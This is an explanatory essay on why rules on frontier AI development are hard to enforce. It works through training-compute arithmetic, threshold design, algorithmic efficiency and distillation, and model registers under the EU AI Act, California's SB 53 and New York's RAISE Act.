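# Why rules on frontier AI development are hard to enforce, and what control points would help

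## What a regulator of frontier AI development has to see

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments and researchers have proposed rules on building them because the models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or might themselves act against their makers' intentions. Some proposals would require developers to declare what they are working on, some would require them to ask permission, and some would ban building models above a certain size. Any of these rules binds only the developers whom an authority can find, check and stop. This is harder to do with AI developers than with factories, because most of what goes into a model and everything that comes out of it is information.

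### How a frontier model comes about

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms (the code that sets how a model learns) and compute, meaning computing work and the hardware that does it. Skilled people bring the three together. The paper also divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Newer models have long since surpassed Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, but it is a convenient example because Meta published an unusually full account of it, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

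In the design stage, engineers choose the model's structure, its data and its size, which is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Meta first trained many small models and extrapolated from them to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). It settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

The training run comes next. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This process repeats many times. Meta ran it on about 16,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips built for AI work, linked by fast cables in a data centre. The chips work in step, so one failure can halt all of them, and Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The system regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model,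 called a checkpoint, so that training doesn't have to start again after each interruption.

Enhancement, which Meta calls post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Meta did six rounds of it. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that this stage typically takes much less compute than the main training. Developers have since devoted much more compute to it, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the software rewards success. So a count of only the compute used in the main training now leaves out more than it did before. Deployment is the stage at which people use the model. Running a finished model to get answers or actions is called inference.

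Training produces the weights, the final values of the model's parameters. Anyone who has the file can run the model. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper by a physicist and former US energy official who doubts that development rules can work, says such files "can be copied in seconds". That is about right inside a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up roughly 810 gigabytes, which the 400-gigabit links between Meta's chips could carry in 16 seconds. An office line of one gigabit per second would need a little under two hours. A regulator who arrives after training ends may be looking for a file that is already on any number of disks, and unfinished versions exist even earlier, as checkpoints saved during training. The chips and the building, by contrast, stay in place for the months that training takes.

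### Rules on development and rules on use

Much of what people call AI regulation covers how banks, employers or hospitals use models rather than how developers build them. Koonin, who insists on this distinction, regards rules on lending, hiring or medical diagnosis as feasible and already under way. He thinks people use the apparent feasibility of these rules to make rules on development look workable too.

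A regulator of frontier AI development has to see different things than a regulator of lending does. A lender has an address, a charter it wants to keep, and rejected applicants who complain. A model still in training has no customers, and outsiders may not know the training run is happening.

Whether to regulate the use of AI models or the models themselves is a long-running argument, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sets out both sides. Supporters of rules on use want developers to be free to experiment without licences and technical standards. Supporters of rules on models reply that their approach puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to adopt the technology. Carnegie finds serious objections to both, and adds that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. Rules on use also do little against a person who has the weights and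 means harm, or against a model that is dangerous while still in its developer's hands. People want rules on development because of these cases, even though such rules are hard to enforce.

### Registration, licensing and blanket restriction

Suppose a company plans a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total is the usual measure of how large a run is.)

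Under registration, the company files a declaration with the authority, which cannot refuse the training run. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist's summary of workshops held in 2023, compares this to the way corporations register in the American states where they want to do business. Nobody could legally sell, buy or use an unregistered model, which would give honest developers a reason to register. The register might record how much compute the model took, what went into it, how it did on tests for dangerous capabilities, and how the developer protects it.

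Under licensing, a company has to wait for the authority's approval, which the authority can refuse. This gives the authority more power, but it also has to know more, because it needs grounds for refusing. Toner and Fist list licences to train among the ideas that were hard to implement at the time, when good practice in managing the risks of frontier models was still immature and agencies had little expertise in AI. Licensing also faces a political obstacle in the US, where an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and, as Koonin reports, expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.

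A blanket restriction is a ban, cap or pause that applies to everyone, however careful they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed international agreements that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four would make the company's training run illegal for anyone. The other two would allow it with a licence, because they require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban training only above 10²⁷.

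Different kinds of rule can be combined, and one kind can turn into another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider confirms the notice before supplying a large number of chips. This is formally a registration rule, but because access to chips depends on the notice, an authority that can reject the notice is in effect issuing licences. The Board says the approach could enable a licensing system.

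Missing one developer also matters more under some rules than others. A register that omits one developer is still useful for the rest, but a cap meant to prevent any model above it from existing may fail entirely if one developer evades it. The developers who complied would then have given something up for nothing.

### Finding, checking and stopping

To enforce a rule, a regulator must be able to do three things. It has to find everyone the rule covers, including those who would rather not come forward. It has to check what they are doing against what they declared or what the rule allows. And it has to stop those who break the rule, by cutting off something they need or imposing a penalty they take seriously.

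Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work along similar lines, but organise it around chips. New chips must go only to monitored facilities, existing hidden chips must be found, and no monitored facility may break the agreement. The first two tasks involve finding, and the last combines checking with stopping. They judge that finding hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They analyse only technical feasibility, and say that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles sooner.

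An authority can easily have one ability without the others. It may know exactly where a data centre is but not what its chips are computing. The same hardware trains models and runs them, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI compute goes to inference. Koonin goes further and claims that training a model of 70 billion parameters on rented machines is indistinguishable from forecasting the weather. That may be true for an observer outside the building, but it is much less obvious for the company that rents out the machines.

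According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the methods for understanding a model's inner workings are not good enough to verify those workings to another party. Now or fairly soon, outsiders can verify how much compute a developer has, where it is, how much goes to training, and where the data came from. A regulator would mostly check these facts and infer the rest.

A regulator may be unable to stop a laboratory even if it knows everything the laboratory is doing. Koonin thinks a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights. He concludes that AI has no physical chokepoint and that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined actor. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute is a chokepoint, because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips that somebody can see, count and withhold. Part of this disagreement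 is about scale. Koonin has in mind someone working from a bedroom or a bunker, while Sastry and colleagues have in mind a large data centre, so it helps to work out which of the two a frontier training run needs.

### How large a training run is

A simple formula gives the compute of a training run:

**training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six comes from counting. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes two operations plus four. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the formula as the standard approximation, with one adjustment: in a mixture-of-experts model, where only some of the parameters work on any given token, only those active parameters count. For Llama 3.1 405B the sum is

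6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which matches the figure that Meta gives.

Working out how much hardware a given number of FLOP requires depends on the speed of a chip. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the number format Meta used. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Meta got about 4 × 10¹⁴ from each, or 41% of the maximum. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips would take 67 days if nothing broke, which fits Meta's mention of a 54-day stretch within the main training.

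A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a little under three times as large. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold for developers at that size. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one H100 would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to finish the run. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts of electricity, or one kilowatt each, which gives 32 megawatts for the run. This estimate is on the low side. The chip alone draws up to 700 watts, which leaves about 300 for the servers around it, the network and the cooling. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which would put the same run at about 42 megawatts.

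Nothing fixes the ninety days, however. A developer in less of a hurry can manage with a smaller site:

| Length of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | H100s needed | Power at 1 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 96,000 | 96 MW |
| 90 days | about 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 180 days | about 16,000 | 16 MW |
| 1 year | about 8,000 | 8 MW |

Even the last row requires far more hardware than a person could run in a bedroom. Someone could rent that much, but the firm that owns it would notice. Koonin's picture better fits smaller models and people who download weights that someone else paid to train.

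The same arithmetic can convert hardware use into FLOP, which makes it useful for checking. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press report, describes a European Commission example in which 370,000 hours of H100 time come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At Llama's 41%, the result would be about 5.3 × 10²³, so the Commission's example assumes that the chips do useful work nearly half the time. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers may estimate from the hardware or from the model's design, provided the result is accurate to within 30%. An authority that has both the developer's description of the model and the data centre's record of chip hours can compare the estimates from each. A large gap would need explaining, though failed runs, side experiments and post-training all use chip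 hours that the formula leaves out.

Newer chips lower all these numbers. With chips twice as fast as an H100, the ninety-day run needs half as many, or 16,000. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If that continues, a run that needs 32 megawatts on one year's chips will need about 20 on the next year's and about 12.5 the year after. A regulator enforcing a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

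## Deciding which models and developers the rule covers

Better chips let developers do the same training at a smaller site. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is a harder problem for drafters because the rule has to state which models it covers. Most lawmakers have used a compute threshold, so the rule applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

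### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A rule on development has to apply before anyone can test the finished model. Training compute suits this because developers have to plan it, and one that books tens of thousands of chips for three months has a fair idea of the total beforehand. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that third parties can check the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a threshold covers only the best-funded developers.

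Capability has also risen with compute. As developers train larger models on more text, the models' errors in predicting the next token fall predictably, and developers use these patterns, known as scaling laws, to forecast how good a model will be. The research group Epoch AI found the pattern across 231 language models. But Erben and colleagues report that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task. This is a problem for regulators, who usually worry about particular tasks, such as breaking into computer systems or designing a pathogen.

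Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in machine learning shows that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. Most supporters of that threshold in California meant it as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, favour thresholds, but also treat them as a filter for deciding what regulators should examine more closely.

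| Rule | Training compute above which it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | in force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | in force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | revoked in January 2025 |

Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European line and below the Californian one. Crossing the European line creates only a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (the official text as of July 2026). The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if someone has already noticed the model.

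### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. They filter the training data so that each token teaches the model more, change the model's structure so that each token passes through fewer parameters, and improve the procedure that updates the parameters. A capability that once required a training run above the threshold can then be reached by runs below it.

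Take a capability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years

**compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ**

Three years of threefold annual improvement means dividing the compute by 27. The table also shows how many H100s could finish the smaller run in ninety days, at the speed Meta got from its chips, and how long it takes for the compute needed to reach the capability to fall below the European threshold.

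| Improvement per year | Compute needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Time to fall below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 1,200 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 150 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | about 8 | 10 months |

Today's run would need about 32,000 H100s. Eight fit in a single server.

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, halving every 14 months gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the European line, and halving every 5 months gives 6.8 × 10²³. The estimate covers the years up to 2023 and may not hold now. The sixfold rate comes from a December 2025 paper by Ho and other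 colleagues. The sixteenfold rate, from the same month, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and it is safest to treat it as a high case.

These estimates differ so much partly because a proper measurement would require training large models with and without each improvement, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. Pistillo and colleagues note that leading developers have also become reluctant to publish how much compute they use. Also, a small model that learned from a large model's answers looks very efficient because its compute total leaves out the large model's training.

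So far developers have mostly used the savings to train larger models. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The leading models have therefore tended to rise above a fixed compute threshold, while the compute needed to match last year's leaders falls towards it.

### Capability that the training total leaves out

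Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by using more compute for each answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and tends to do better the longer it is allowed to work. Each extra token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000. The training total includes none of this compute, and two people with the same weights can get quite different results depending on how much of it they use.

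Ball and Ramakrishnan give the 2025 example of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. They think its training is unlikely to have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, but this is a guess because the figure isn't public.

Further training of an existing model poses a different problem because the extra run may use little compute compared with the original. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as its main training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, on post-training, which improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. Almost nobody who modifies a model will reach the compute threshold if a law counts only the extra run, but counting the original run too means that a small firm adjusting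 a large open-weight model is held to the combined total. SB 53 counts both runs. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for modified models of 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning and a cost of more than $10 million.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a teacher of 405 billion parameters writes a million worked answers of 5,000 tokens each, and a student of 32 billion parameters trains on them:

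writing the answers: 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

training the student on them: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

Both sums are thousands of times smaller than the 10²⁵ threshold. The preamble to the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces) in the total, but that makes almost no difference here. Erben and colleagues would count a teacher's work when it depends on the student's current state, but not the production of data sets that anyone could reuse. That wouldn't put this student over the threshold either. The student would exceed it only if the teacher's own training were counted, but then so would every small chatbot trained on a large model's answers.

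How much ability the student gains this way is less clear. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after training on synthetic data, which took about 2% as much compute as its original training. They add that small models seem to be less flexible across subjects than large ones, and cite a 2025 study by Hsiao and Dutta in which reasoning improved across a broader range of tests at about 1.6 billion parameters. So a narrow skill may be much easier to pass on than general ability, which does not reassure a regulator concerned about one narrow, dangerous skill.

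Finally, developers surround models with software, often called scaffolding, that lets a model search the web, run code or hand parts of a task to other models. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2023 review which found that improvements made after training, including scaffolding, could help a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The review covered much weaker models than today's, so the range may have changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that Anthropic had confirmed by June 2025 that some of its leading products run several models in parallel. They doubt that hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

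### Covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones

In Europe, the more visible error so far is covering too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported for the regulatory news service MLex that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that the present threshold would bring in older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would use up the regulator's limited time. Training compute can also overstate a single model's capability, because when a developer merges two separately trained models, the compute may add up even though the capability doesn't.

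A threshold can also miss models it should cover, and this error is harder to see because developers don't file reports on models below the threshold. For example, the biological threshold in the US order applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Pistillo and colleagues cite an analysis showing that a developer could train on every known protein sequence, add enough other data that the training set was no longer "primarily" biological, and stay under the general threshold of 10²⁶.

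Raising a threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Erben and colleagues distinguish two aims a regulator might have. If the aim is to learn what is coming by examining the first models to reach a new level, the threshold should rise with the largest runs, and compute works tolerably well as the measure. If the aim is to cover every model with a given capability, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop below 5 × 10²³ within three years, a level that many ordinary companies and some universities could exceed. A cap has to meet this second aim, although the first is enough for a registration rule.

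Thresholds also encourage developers to manage which computing they count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the questions a definition has to settle. If a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? Does an experimental technique count if it brought no improvement? If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, does all its computing count as training? They also describe a case where a covered model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold.

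Honest measurements are also imprecise. Erben and colleagues compared estimates from hardware use with estimates from model design and found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. An error of that size matters only near the threshold, but a developer who wants to avoid the rule has good reason to stay just below it.

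### Thresholds that move

The obvious fix is to update the number. The AI Act tells the Commission to amend it "when necessary" by delegated act, which the Commission can adopt without reopening the law. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also backed a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relies on an internal note that MLex saw, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April 2026 Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and the official text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

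The EU's experience suggests that the power to update thresholds isn't enough. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey of US federal agencies, which found that agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a fixed interval for reviews. They also suggest that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year, or a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance one set at a tenth the size of the largest known training run.

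An automatic line needs no political decision, but it depends on knowing the size of the largest training run, which the developer may keep secret. A company can also drop out of coverage because a rival completed a larger run, even though its own model is as capable as before. Frequent changes in either direction make it hard for developers to plan products over several years.

### Capability tests

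Regulators could test what a model can do instead of using training compute as a proxy. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes combining scores on several public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. Each test's weight would be calculated with principal components analysis, a statistical method, based on how scores vary together across models. The authority would then choose a reference model, whose combined score would be the threshold. The same threshold would apply to efficient models, distilled models and models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

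However, general ability is only a stand-in for danger. Another study for the Joint Research Centre finds that tests for specific risks, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, are still in development. It suggests reserving the costly tests for models that have already passed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk settings.

A more basic objection is that a test needs a model, so developers can't use it to learn before training whether the rule will apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous properties emerge during training, they are hardest to establish then. They also worry that developers will have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under the rule. This objection is weaker where an outside body runs the tests, but that body has to know the model exists and have access to it.

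### Rules on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment proposes covering the largest developers instead of using model thresholds as the main trigger. Its sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American regulators already oversee many banks and insurers as firms rather than product by product, because financial products change faster than the firms that sell them.

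The duties could then reach risks that aren't features of any one model, such as a stolen training method, a disloyal employee or a powerful model that the developer uses only in-house. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A high enough threshold would also exempt start-ups.

SB 53 uses a compute threshold to decide who is a frontier developer, then applies its heavier duties only to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but it is a poor measure of the size of a laboratory that is funded by investors and has nothing to sell yet.

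A company might split itself up so that no part spends enough to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. This is convincing for an American company with audited accounts, but less so for a foreign one whose books the regulator can't inspect. Their definition of covered research also brings back part of the problem they want to avoid. It refers to work aimed at reasoning comparable to typical human cognition or better, so someone still has to judge which projects count toward the spending total.

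Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. In the worked example, at the slowest of the three rates, the run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2.6 million H100-hours in three years' time. That would cost roughly $5 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Even if staff and failed experiments raised the cost twentyfold, it would be a tenth of the $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for such developers. They write that strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close coordination between governments. The only measure they consider amply justified in that situation is heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

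## Registering developers and models

The lightest duty a law can place on the developers it covers is to declare themselves. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) describe in detail what this might involve. They propose that each country keep a database of frontier models, without licences or mandatory safety standards, because they think tests and safety practices are still too immature for either. They also want a government agency to run the database directly, so that its staff learn about AI.

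### What a register would hold

The developer would give its legal name, address and an emergency contact. For each model, it would state the number of parameters, the training compute, and the amount and origin of the training data. It would also describe how it protects the weights, whether the public may download them, and how it watches for misuse after release, and it would share the results of any tests it had chosen to run.

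The proposal asks developers for little information about hardware. They would report the total computing capacity of their clusters and name any cloud provider they used, but they wouldn't say where the data centres are, because a list of locations would help spies and saboteurs. Governments don't always keep sensitive records safe, and McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015. But leaving out the locations makes enforcement harder, because inspectors wouldn't know which buildings to visit. The name of the cloud provider may be more useful, because the provider has records of who used which chips.

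Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. They often release many versions of a model, so similar versions could share an entry as a "family". A developer would file a full new entry only when a version exceeded the best in its family by about 20% in size, training compute, data or performance on a test of a dangerous capability. To discourage developers from putting everything in one family, any requirement on one version would apply to the whole family.

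Waiting until deployment to register models spares developers from registering experiments they never release, and the figures are more accurate by then. But it leaves out models that a developer uses only in-house. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it during testing. They want governments to see into development eventually, as they do in some other industries. American drug companies, for example, must register a new drug before clinical trials begin. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues judged that seeing into development would need much more government infrastructure than registering models at release.

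A developer that failed to register would pay a percentage of its annual turnover, but McKernon and colleagues expect most of the pressure to come from customers. Businesses would have to check that any model above the threshold was on the register, and could face fines themselves if they used one that wasn't. A phone maker or search engine would therefore insist on a guarantee from its AI supplier. American pharmacies already have a similar duty to check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Businesses would thus help the regulator enforce the rule, but they would put no pressure on a developer without customers. McKernon and colleagues also don't think prosecuting individual chatbot users would be a good use of public money.

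### The duties that exist

Under Executive Order 14110, the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 that developers report every quarter on large training runs, including any planned for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought this would put constant pressure on developers and add little useful information. President Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the rule.

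The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the Act's compute threshold, or of knowing that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. The notification duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

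California's SB 53 relies on publication more than registration. Covered developers publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the California Department of Technology, the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center receives reports of serious incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from models that developers use in-house.

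New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. From then on, under the statute's section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or something material changes. A company that trains its models in Texas and sells access to New Yorkers would still have to file, because it deploys them in New York.

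| Law | What the developer has to send | Deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | notice that a model reaches the threshold | two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | report of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
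| New York, RAISE Act | disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | state has given no details |

The last cell is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which reported in November that the state may act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. The office in charge is also new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment on 21 September, seven weeks before the portal opened. A unit that the state's attorney general announced on 17 November will handle enforcement in court, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

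China has been collecting filings for longer. McKernon and colleagues describe rules, announced in 2021 and since extended, under which companies whose algorithms generate content or could influence public opinion must file basic details and a self-assessment within 10 days of publication. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have also had to pass a security assessment. In practice they wait for clearance before launching, which makes the system closer to licensing. China's internet regulator announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024. The filings are mainly meant to control AI's effect on public opinion, and they don't cover models that companies use only in-house.

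There is much less evidence so far about the American laws. New York can't penalise anyone under the RAISE Act before January 2027. California's annual summaries of incident reports begin in the same month, and New York's begin a year later. New York's summaries will contain only anonymous totals, and its incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Outsiders therefore won't be able to check a particular company's record.

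### Whether training outruns reporting

If a developer can plan, train and release a model between two reports, the register won't include the model until after its release. How serious this is depends on how long training runs last. Epoch AI published a formula for the longest run worth doing in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If it starts later, it can buy better chips, use better methods and spend more money, but it has less time to train. Let *g* be the rate at which these advantages grow per year, taken together. A run that starts *L* years before the date then gets an amount of useful computing proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Written out, this is

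**L = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)**

where each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. If computing per dollar improves 1.37 times a year, training methods threefold and spending 3.5-fold, the rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. They add up to about 2.67, so the longest worthwhile run is 0.375 years, or four and a half months.

This result depends heavily on spending. The formula assumes that a developer buys all its chips at the start, so one with a fast-growing budget has a strong reason to wait. Epoch AI has since argued that developers can add new chips during a run, so it leaves spending out. Using slightly different hardware figures, it gets 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026 it added a more complicated formula to the original report, for a developer that buys more chips as money comes in but keeps the training method it began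 with. With the three growth rates above, that formula gives a little over six months.

A run of four and a half months will always be under way on at least one quarterly reporting date. With reports every six months, about a quarter of such runs would start and finish between two dates. But the formula gives a maximum, and developers can train faster if they have enough chips. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer renting chips has a reason to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on very many chips. A 30-day run has only a one in three chance of being under way on a quarterly reporting date, and if it falls between two dates, the authority first hears about it after the weights exist.

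More frequent reporting would help, but it is better to start the reporting period earlier. The Commerce Department's proposal would have covered the 30-day run in advance, as long as the developer had already planned it when it filed its last report. Similarly, the two weeks for the European notice can start when the developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. A developer has plenty of time to fill in a form while it arranges the chips. Fast development therefore makes a register ineffective only if the law ties the deadline to the calendar or to a model's release.

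The register can still go out of date quickly. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the lead has changed hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, it changes nearly twice between quarterly reports and nearly four times between the twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues propose. An official who relied on the register to identify the most capable model would often be wrong. The delay matters less for identifying who is responsible for a model, because the new leader will often come from a company that has already registered.

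### Late, false and missing entries

A late entry is the easiest problem to deal with, because anyone can compare a model's release date with its filing date. But the fine has to be large enough to matter. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, New York's $1 million fine for a first violation is about ten minutes of sales, while Europe's fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion. The New York fine might still hurt if it became public and worried customers, but a company in a close race could easily decide that filing a few weeks late was worth the money.

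False entries are harder to spot because they can look as complete as true ones. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars to cheat official emissions tests, and regulators found out after researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. McKernon and colleagues cite a penalty of $4.3 billion, which was about 1.9% of a year's sales. Outsiders can test a released model in a similar way, but this won't tell them how much compute went into it or how well the developer guards the weights. They can't test an unreleased model at all. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that New York's new state testing centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

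Registers of dangerous materials are usually backed by inspections. American laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins have to register, and inspectors confirm what they declare. The new AI laws mostly lack such checks, although Illinois will require independent audits from 2027. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets penalties for prohibited statements as well as missing documents, so a developer that lies takes a legal risk. The state still needs evidence of the lie, and employees are probably the best source. Crowell & Moring report that the attorney general's office has encouraged complaints from people who work in AI, and California's law protects employees who report problems.

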